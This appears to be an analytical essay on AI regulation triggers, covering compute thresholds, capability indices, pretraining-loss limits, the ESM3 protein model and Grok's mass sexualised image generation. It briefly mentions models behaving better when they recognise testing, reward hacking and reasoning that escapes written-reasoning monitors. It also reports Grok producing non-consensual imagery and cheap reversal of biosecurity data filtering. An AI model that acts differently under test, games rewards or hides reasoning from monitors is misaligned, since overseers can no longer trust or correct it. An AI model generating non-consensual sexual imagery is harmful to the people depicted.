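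They would also classify each system repeatedly, starting with a forecast of its abilities before pre-training and continuing after release. A check before internal testing could have helped with the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while one of the models was still a prototype. Caputo and colleagues consider cyberattacks a promising area for numerical estimates, because small attacks usually come before large ones and existing incident-reporting systems would record them. Those records depend on companies having to report the attacks.

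Caputo and colleagues' proposal to weigh benefits is harder to apply. Defenders can use the same skills as attackers, so a rule that counted only the attacks would overstate the case for restricting a model. But Caputo and colleagues admit that nobody can yet measure the benefits well enough for a fair comparison, and until someone can, developers have an obvious interest in estimating them generously. Anthropic already has to explain in each risk report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and its own executives approve that explanation.

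Caputo and colleagues call the acceptable level of risk a political question that governments have so far left to the companies. Even an honest company can set a limit only on its own risk. If five developers each accepted an independent 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one would cause it would be about 4.9 per cent, almost exactly the level described as unacceptable in the Oxford illustration.

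## Frontier Claude models trained below 10^26 operations

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish made the same disclosure on X and clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. A reply in the thread points out that because the disclosure covers only "most" of the models, the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

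California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not treat a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic therefore does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases such a model, or report incidents involving it to the state. Anthropic remains a frontier developer as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold, so it must still publish a safety framework. A company that has never trained a model above the threshold has no duties under these laws.

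*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's essay by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he expects a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any training run, even if it does nothing to slow its own research. The same account says that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, the EU's figure.

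On 30 November, David Sacks objected to a threshold of 10^25 operations after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal safety legislation, EconoTimes reports. Sacks' worry about smaller developers does not apply to a threshold that covers only large ones. He also overestimated the compute used for some of the leading models. Anthropic disclosed four days later that they were trained with less than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the proposed threshold.

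### Why a fixed threshold drifts away from capability

A legislature that sets a threshold in operations is assuming that a given number of operations will produce a certain level of capability, but better training methods change that level quickly. As developers choose their data more carefully and improve the design of their models, a model reaches the same loss with less compute. For example, DeepSeek-V3 has a "mixture of experts" design, which uses its parameters selectively.

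If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability after t years is:

compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations two years ago now takes 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24. This is less than DeepSeek-V3 used, and at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices it would cost about $2 million instead of $70 million. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

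| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 27 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 8 months |

Anthropic's policy on automated research treats the threefold rate as normal for a year, and in its example, a doubling of overall progress requires a 27-fold rate. The last column also shows how much time a legislature gains by lowering its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. At a sixfold annual rate, Anthropic's proposal would offset about 15 months of progress, so it makes sense only if somebody has the power to lower the threshold again.

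A single yearly rate is a simplification. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A rate measured at the frontier may therefore overstate how fast the compute needed for an old ability falls for a developer training at a hundredth of that scale.

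Reinforcement learning after pretraining further weakens the link between operations and ability. The developer has the model attempt many problems, scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. Laws that count later training include the operations this takes, but those operations can add much more ability than the same number of extra operations in pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the research group's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The speedup began in about April 2024 and roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers from OpenAI's own figures that its pretraining hardly improved between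 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the company's progress in that period must have come from later training and reasoning.

Distillation adds to the drift, because the small model's count leaves out the compute that went into its teacher.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total compute may therefore remain a good sign of what it can build, even after the compute used to train any one model no longer is. That favours the entity-based triggers that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, which are based on a company's research spending.

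### Abilities that grow after training

A model's measured ability can keep growing after training ends, even though its count of training operations is final. Letting it work longer on a problem gives it more chances to explore, detect mistakes and start again. The operations this takes are called run-time compute, or test-time compute, and evaluators usually cap them by limiting the number of tokens the model can process.

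The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran frontier models with much higher token caps. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. About 8 per cent of the tasks in AISI's own set of narrow hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

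AISI also estimated how long a hacking task can be, in the time a skilled human would need, before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. For models at the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this limit from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that the limit doubles every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. The twentyfold increase in run-time compute therefore gave about the same gain as a year of new models, and no training-compute threshold would have captured it.

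AISI estimates that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an evaluator can mistake a lack of tokens for a lack of ability. Newer models gained more from extra compute than older ones. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or, in hacking, by trying out an exploit.

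Some models now keep improving when given far more compute for a task than they ever used on a single task in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls this "compute extrapolation" and expects it to make dangerous abilities much harder to test for. A developer that tests a model only with as much compute per task as it used in training could miss abilities that appear when a customer pays for more.

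*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts run-time compute among several "non-model gains", improvements that do not depend on a better base model. In one example, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba matched OpenAI's o3-mini (on o3-mini's high setting) by repeatedly combining its own attempts at an answer. By the usual formula, a model of that size would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, over 25 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

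Other gains come from the software around the model. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find an unknown vulnerability in real software. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system of this kind around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Once someone has built such a system, others can copy it easily. Goemans and colleagues also consider assets the developer lacks, such as a government's classified data on pathogens. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Only the few organisations that hold such assets can benefit.

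Most of the paper's contributors work at Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in rules that do not rest only on model developers. But they do not propose to drop the rules for models, and accept that a weak base model limits what anyone can build on it. Their most useful suggestion is that developers test what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for its highest possible ability, which nobody can establish. A regulator could make this a definite test by specifying, for instance, a criminal group with $100,000 and one month.

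### The 2024 debate about thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made an early case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). No model in use at the time met President Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations, so Hooker saw it as a bet that dangers would appear at a larger scale. She thought policymakers were overconfident about which abilities emerge at which scale, and that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Small recent models were already outperforming much larger old ones. She recommended thresholds that adjust as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

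Heim and Koessler defended compute in the same year, but only as a first filter. False alarms are acceptable in a first filter because a closer look will clear the harmless models, but misses must be rare because nobody looks again at the models it lets through. Anthropic's disclosure shows that a threshold of 10^26 operations now misses some of the most capable models in the world, which is much worse than the cases Hooker could point to in 2024.

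Hooker correctly predicted the drift, but the defence of compute thresholds as filters still holds if the threshold is low enough to catch the models that matter and there is another way to reach those it misses. The EU has such a route, since the Commission can designate a model below its threshold. California and New York do not, so compute determines whether a model is covered there, a use Heim and Koessler never recommended.

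### Replacing compute with a score or a ranking

Three substitutes are under discussion: an index that combines many benchmarks, a model's distance from the best current model, and pretraining loss.

| Trigger | Who can measure it | When | How a developer could stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer; a cloud provider can confirm it | Before training | Use better methods, or distil another company's model |
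| Benchmark index | Anyone with access to the model | After training, and again when tools or budgets change | Test with too little run-time compute, or without the best tools |
| Distance from the best model | A body with comparable scores from every leading developer | After training; the result changes with each better model | Stay just outside the range, or wait for a rival to raise the top score |
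| Pretraining loss | The developer, or an auditor with access to the base model | After pretraining, before reinforcement learning | Change the training objective, or add heavy reinforcement learning to a weaker base |

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends on the gap between the two:

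chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of succeeding at it, and a stronger model does better. The method can place models on one scale even if they took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. Notes titled *Epoch AI* report that Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch's because few benchmarks link the two versions. A law that named a score would also have to specify whose index it meant.

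An index reflects gains from reinforcement learning and, if the testers allow them, from run-time compute and tools. Kaplan argues that it is also hard to manipulate, because a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. But the results also depend on the test conditions. AISI found that one recent model's 80 per cent time horizon on hacking tasks was around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and 4 hours with 50 million. A developer could truthfully report the lower result, so a rule would have to fix the token budget and the tools. Even then, the score would arrive after training, too late to trigger duties to protect the model during training.

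A fixed score has an advantage over a fixed number of operations because it still covers models that reach it with less compute as efficiency improves. But as models improve, more of them will pass the score, just as more have passed the EU's threshold.

Measuring distance from the best model avoids that growth. Suppose the law covered every model within 10 points of the highest score on Anthropic's index. In November 2026 the best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, so the law would cover anything above 169.4, including GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4 and June's Fable 5 at 169.9. But Anthropic also had an unreleased model that scored 186.3. If that model counted, the cut-off would rise to 176.3, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would drop out, and Astra would stay in by a tenth of a point. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public one, which could easily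 change the scores by more than a tenth of a point.

Fable 5 would drop out even though it had not changed. This is the "moving target problem" that Hacker and colleagues found in the AI Act. A relative trigger would also let one company's private research determine whether another company's product was regulated. Such a trigger suits duties meant for whoever is furthest ahead, such as watching for abilities nobody has seen before, but not duties such as incident reporting, which should last as long as people use the model.

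### OpenAI's common limits on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would be voluntary and would stop development instead of triggering legal duties, but a legislature could use the same measurements to do either.

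To calculate loss, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text it had not seen:

loss = −average of log(probability of the correct token)

Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity. GPT-4o's loss on OpenAI's test data is roughly 0.904. With natural logarithms, this means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

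Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, although he does not know which abilities. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. If the recent rate continues, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits the test data are limited, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

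The case for loss is that it summarises broad ability in one number and, unlike most benchmarks, does not soon reach a limit. It can also serve as a warning of abilities that nobody has written a test for, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Unlike compute, it reflects better pretraining methods, so it would have registered the improvement behind Anthropic's smaller training runs.

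Comparing losses between companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, and the second looks much closer to Pachocki's range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test data.

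Kaplan has three objections, which 机器之心 describes. The first is that pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

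The second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, because customers do not pay for low loss. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train the model on a different objective, without harming the finished product. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would need to read the training code and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

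Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining could make models less safe. Developers would put more reinforcement learning into weaker base models, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score at the expense of what people want. He compares four Claude models whose later training took place at about the same time. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. The evidence is thin because there are only four models, and Kaplan acknowledges that the largest was also the most likely to recognise it was being tested, which could explain its good behaviour.

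OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a stronger base model can do more reasoning without writing it down, when developers currently rely on that written reasoning to monitor their models. Kaplan concedes the point but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. The two companies have identified different routes to capability, and limiting only one would push developers towards the other. Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" could include a limit on both, so Kaplan's objections apply mainly to a limit on loss alone. They also bear on Anthropic's own decision, which Amodei announced on 30 November, to postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, though he said staff would use the time for alignment and for protecting the model's weights.

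A limit also leaves developers free to keep improving their methods, a problem that Anthropic raised too, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues call the result an "overhang", a stock of discoveries that somebody could steal, or that a company could use all at once if the limit were relaxed. They still support the proposal because a delay is worth having and developers could amend a flawed standard later. That is reasonable for a proposal to slow AI down, but as a legal trigger, loss would work better for a light duty, such as notifying a regulator before reinforcement learning starts, because a developer has little reason to distort the number just to avoid a notification.

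Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of the finished model's abilities and tests of whether it can evade monitoring. He would also measure how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved humans remain. Most of these require access to models before release. By September 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8, more than any model it had released by early December. Both companies have committed to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to that of employees and could test such models. Kaplan also supports a waiting period of a few days before a company uses a new model in its own research on AI capabilities. Whether that is long enough depends on the tests. AISI's results suggest that the most informative ones, which use tasks that would take a person a week, need billions of tokens.

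## ESM3, a biology model below the compute line

A test of general ability would identify the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because they can do most of what the best models can do. It would miss ESM3, which designs proteins but cannot hold a conversation, write a program or answer an exam question. Training its largest version took about a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Some researchers still want the EU to put it in the same tier as the leading language models, because capabilities that help design a vaccine could also help design a biological weapon.

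### What ESM3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Their order (the sequence) determines the shape the chain folds into (the structure), and the shape largely determines what the protein does (its function). In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) turned all three into tokens, hid some of the tokens and trained ESM3 to fill in the gaps. A user supplies whatever is known, such as the shape of one region and a keyword for the function, and the model proposes the rest.

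ESM3's best-known product is a green fluorescent protein, a relative of the one that makes some jellyfish glow. EvolutionaryScale, the model's developer, reports in *ESM3* that it made 96 of the model's designs in a laboratory and found a dim one unlike any in nature. It then had the model start from that design, made 96 more and found one about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins. The new protein differs from its closest known relative at 96 of 229 positions, a gap that the company estimates would take evolution 500 million years. Models of this kind also help defend against disease. BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier one to study the COVID virus, and it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them.

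ESM3 comes in several sizes, each trained separately. The technical appendix, *ESM3 suplement*, gives approximate token counts. The compute figures below for the two smaller versions come from the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token.

| Version | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Through the company's interface |
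| Medium | 7 billion | 560 billion | About 2.4 × 10^22 | Through the company's interface |
| Open | 1.4 billion | 300 billion | About 2.5 × 10^21 | Free download |

The medium version of ESM3, which generated the fluorescent protein, used about a four-hundredth of the training compute set as the EU's threshold. The open version used a four-thousandth, and its final training run would cost less than $2,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

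### Whether a biology model can be general-purpose

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3's provider should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, as providers in the AI Act's upper tier do. They accept that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way. To change that without new legislation, the Commission would first have to decide that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, and then that it belongs in the upper tier even though its compute is below the threshold.

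Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model must display significant generality, perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into a variety of other systems. ESM3 plainly meets the last condition. The other two depend on whether generality within one science counts. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that folds into a given shape, and label a protein's functions. A biologist would call these distinct tasks, but an outsider might see them all as completing a partial description of a protein, with a different part missing each time.

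Recital 98, part of the Act's preamble, is the best support for the argument. It treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, meaning without human labels. Even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. But the test is too broad, since a large enough weather model would also pass it, and recitals only help to interpret the articles. The typical examples in Recital 99 are models that produce text, audio, images or video.

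The Commission's guidelines, however, suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose AI model, because their 10^23 FLOP indicator also requires a model to generate language, images or video. The Commission reasons that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives it such a wide range of abilities. The guidelines' exception for weather models also covers models of physical systems, which are similar to ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that ESM3 never receives human language, because users can prompt it with function keywords. But choosing keywords from a fixed vocabulary is very different from generating language.

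They also mistakenly attribute the compute of ESM3's largest version to its smallest, and conclude that every version exceeds the 10^23 indicator tenfold. Only the largest does, and the open version, which they focus on because anyone can copy it, falls short of the indicator by a factor of 40.

Both problems can be overcome, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the indicator as "not an absolute rule". Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission's admission that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission could therefore change its mind about biology models without amending the Act.

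Still, the objection that ESM3 lacks generality fits the law better. Legislators created the category because one language model can power thousands of unrelated products, whereas everything people build on ESM3 concerns proteins.

### Whether the Commission could designate it

If ESM3 did count as general-purpose, the second step would be easier, because designation requires no particular amount of compute. The Commission would have to find ESM3 equivalent to the most advanced models, and that would depend on which tasks it compared. ESM3 is far behind the leading models across the full range of tasks, but it was among the best at protein design when it came out.

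Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, supports the narrower comparison. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu refers to separate thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each modality (type of data), and gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs. Qureshi and colleagues take this example as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind. Recital 110 supports their reading, since it mentions biological risks and lower barriers to developing weapons. But the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose. The example would apply to a language model that also processes DNA, so it does not extend the annex to a model that processes only biological sequences.

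The Commission would also need evidence that ESM3's abilities are dangerous. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that no measurements support them.

Even if the ratings are right, researchers can disagree about how much they matter. If the steps are independent and all must succeed, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Making each of four steps 20 per cent more likely to succeed would roughly double the overall chance, since 1.2^4 is about 2.1. That chance would still be close to zero for somebody who had almost no chance of getting through the laboratory work, but the same improvement could be serious for a skilled group.

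A designation would therefore be vulnerable in court, mainly because of the first step. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model under Annex XIII whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take years, but it would address the underlying problem, which is that the Act supervises severe risk only in general-purpose models.

### How much such models add to the danger

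Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) find in their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that AI helps mostly with digital tasks. In one randomised trial of 153 people, novices given mid-2025 language models were not significantly better at completing laboratory tasks, although they made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. In another study, on computer-based biology tasks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also describes a large gap between designing something on a computer and making it, especially for people without expertise.

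These results are only partly reassuring. Language models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis which concludes that the laboratory barrier is overstated. Automated laboratories may also lower that barrier. The trials have little bearing on ESM3, because it gives no laboratory instructions and a novice would hardly know what to ask it. Trained biologists are best placed to use a protein model, and they already have much of the practical skill that novices lack. Chan and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to gain less in relative terms, but warn that even a modest gain for these groups could matter more.

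No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. In the closest result, researchers used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. A pathogen dangerous to people would need several further traits, and a new sequence is not necessarily dangerous.

To keep their models away from the most worrying material, EvolutionaryScale left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3's open version, and the makers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach by training models of an earlier ESM design with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at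 viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. Compared with unfiltered models, filtered models gained only about 36 per cent as much from greater scale when predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues undid this protection by training the filtered models further on the missing data, which restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost no more than about $80 in computing and used less than half of 1 per cent of the original training compute. The Commission's indicator for when a modifier becomes a provider is a third of the original compute, so it would not capture such a change. Restoring the scores also takes suitable data and some technical skill, and does not by itself produce a weapon. Filtering is worth doing because it stops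 casual misuse with little harm to legitimate research, but it is weakest against the skilled groups for whom these models are most useful.

The evidence makes a severe risk from a narrow model plausible, though it does not show that ESM3 is a severe threat today. An index of general capability would not reveal such a risk, because ESM3 could not attempt most of the benchmarks in one. A successor able to design a dangerous pathogen might do no better on them, and would then rank below chatbots that raise no concern. Governor Newsom had this kind of narrow model in mind when he vetoed SB 1047.

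Chan and colleagues instead sort biological abilities by what they could do, who can access them and how bad the consequences could be. They rate protein design as a moderate risk on its own, and a higher risk when the user can also have DNA made or run an automated laboratory. A model's tier can therefore rise because its users gain these means, even if the model stays the same.

### A lower compute line for biology

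The revoked Executive Order 14110 had a simpler remedy, a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The largest ESM3 model used ten times that amount. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that a Chinese protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, had already used six times the threshold, and that more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of it. Compute for such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so the threshold would soon have covered many more.

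One weakness was the word "primarily". Epoch AI pointed out that a developer could train a model with 10^25 operations on text and every known protein sequence without triggering either threshold, because biological data would be a minority of the training data. A legislature could fix this by counting only the operations spent on biological data, whatever their share of the total. If a tenth of that model's operations were spent on biological data, the count would be 10^24, which is above the biological threshold.

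Small models are a harder problem. The version of ESM3 that designed the fluorescent protein used a quarter of the 10^23 threshold, and the open version used a fortieth. The order would have covered a larger version that EvolutionaryScale keeps behind its interface, but missed the one anybody can download. A threshold low enough to cover the open version would also cover many inexpensive academic projects.

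A domain-specific threshold is still useful for a light duty such as notifying a regulator, but heavier duties should depend on tests for particular dangerous abilities. Those tests have to come before release, because the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model once the weights are public. Chan and colleagues report that a survey found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the advanced tools that were examined closely and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. Designating ESM3 now would also not affect the copies people already have.

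### Controls on DNA synthesis

A protein design is just text until somebody makes DNA that encodes it. Many laboratories buy their DNA from commercial suppliers, who can check the order and the customer. These checks apply whether the design came from an open model, a closed model or a person working without AI. They matter more for protein models than for chatbots because, as Chan and colleagues note, a protein model cannot detect what its user intends or refuse a request.

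The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that a federal standards agency has checked, and report suspicious requests. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers, who include most of the people a regulator would worry about.

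Congress could close that gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every supplier selling to American customers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter for mandatory screening signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, so the support does not come only from AI companies, which may find it convenient to ask for rules on another industry. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) adds that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

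Screening has a weakness, since much of the software looks for similarity to known hazards and AI can produce designs that look less familiar. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a test of four tools whose makers had recently updated them for this problem. Two reliably detected even short fragments of redesigned proteins of concern, and further upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still thinks new methods are urgently needed. Developers of protein models could help by letting screening companies test their software against new models before release. Requiring this would make sense at any level of training compute.

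## Sexualised image generators and risk that comes from reach

Almost anyone can use image generators that undress people in photographs. These tools produce non-consensual intimate imagery, which means realistic sexual pictures of identifiable people who never agreed to them. This harm is far more common than the severe harm that a protein model might one day help a few skilled people to do. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, cite interviews with 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse, who suffered isolation and broken social ties as well as immediate distress.

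The models can be far from the frontier. The model card for an early version of Stable Diffusion reports about 150,000 hours of training on A100 chips. Even if the chips had run at full speed, that would be 1.7 × 10^23 operations, a sixtieth of the EU's upper threshold. At realistic speeds the total was probably below 10^23, the Commission's indicative threshold for counting a model as general-purpose at all.

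### Grok on X

According to Fontana and colleagues, making and posting a sexualised image of someone used to take four steps. A person had to find a suitable tool, obtain a photograph of the target, generate the image in private and then post it elsewhere. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the owner of the social network X, reduced this to one step by letting its chatbot Grok edit images on request. A user could reply to a woman's photograph on X with a short instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same public thread.

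Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

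The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, got a higher figure by using a broader definition. It randomly sampled 20,000 images from an 11-day period and classed 65 per cent as sexualised pictures of men, women or children, which implies about 3 million in total. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of 23,000. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

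The figure of 1.8 million is the best supported, because a separate sample is consistent with it. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of more than 20,000 Grok images, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Together, these percentages suggest that about 43 per cent of the images showed women in minimal clothing. But none of these figures is a count of victims. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. CCDH also counted swimwear as sexualised, so some of its 23,000 images of children may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

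Even with these reservations, the scale was new. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, though a still picture of a woman in a bikini is milder than an explicit video.

On 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users. The following week it said that Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly refused requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website.

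Fontana and colleagues collected 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March and examined about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. In about 3 per cent, a user had obtained a sexualised picture of a real person without consent. Most of these conversations had a single target. About four-fifths of the targets appeared to be women, and nearly a quarter were private individuals. The study shows that the abuse continued for weeks after X announced its restrictions, but its figure cannot be compared with CCDH's 65 per cent to work out how far the abuse fell, because it is a much narrower measure.

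### The EU's ban on nudification

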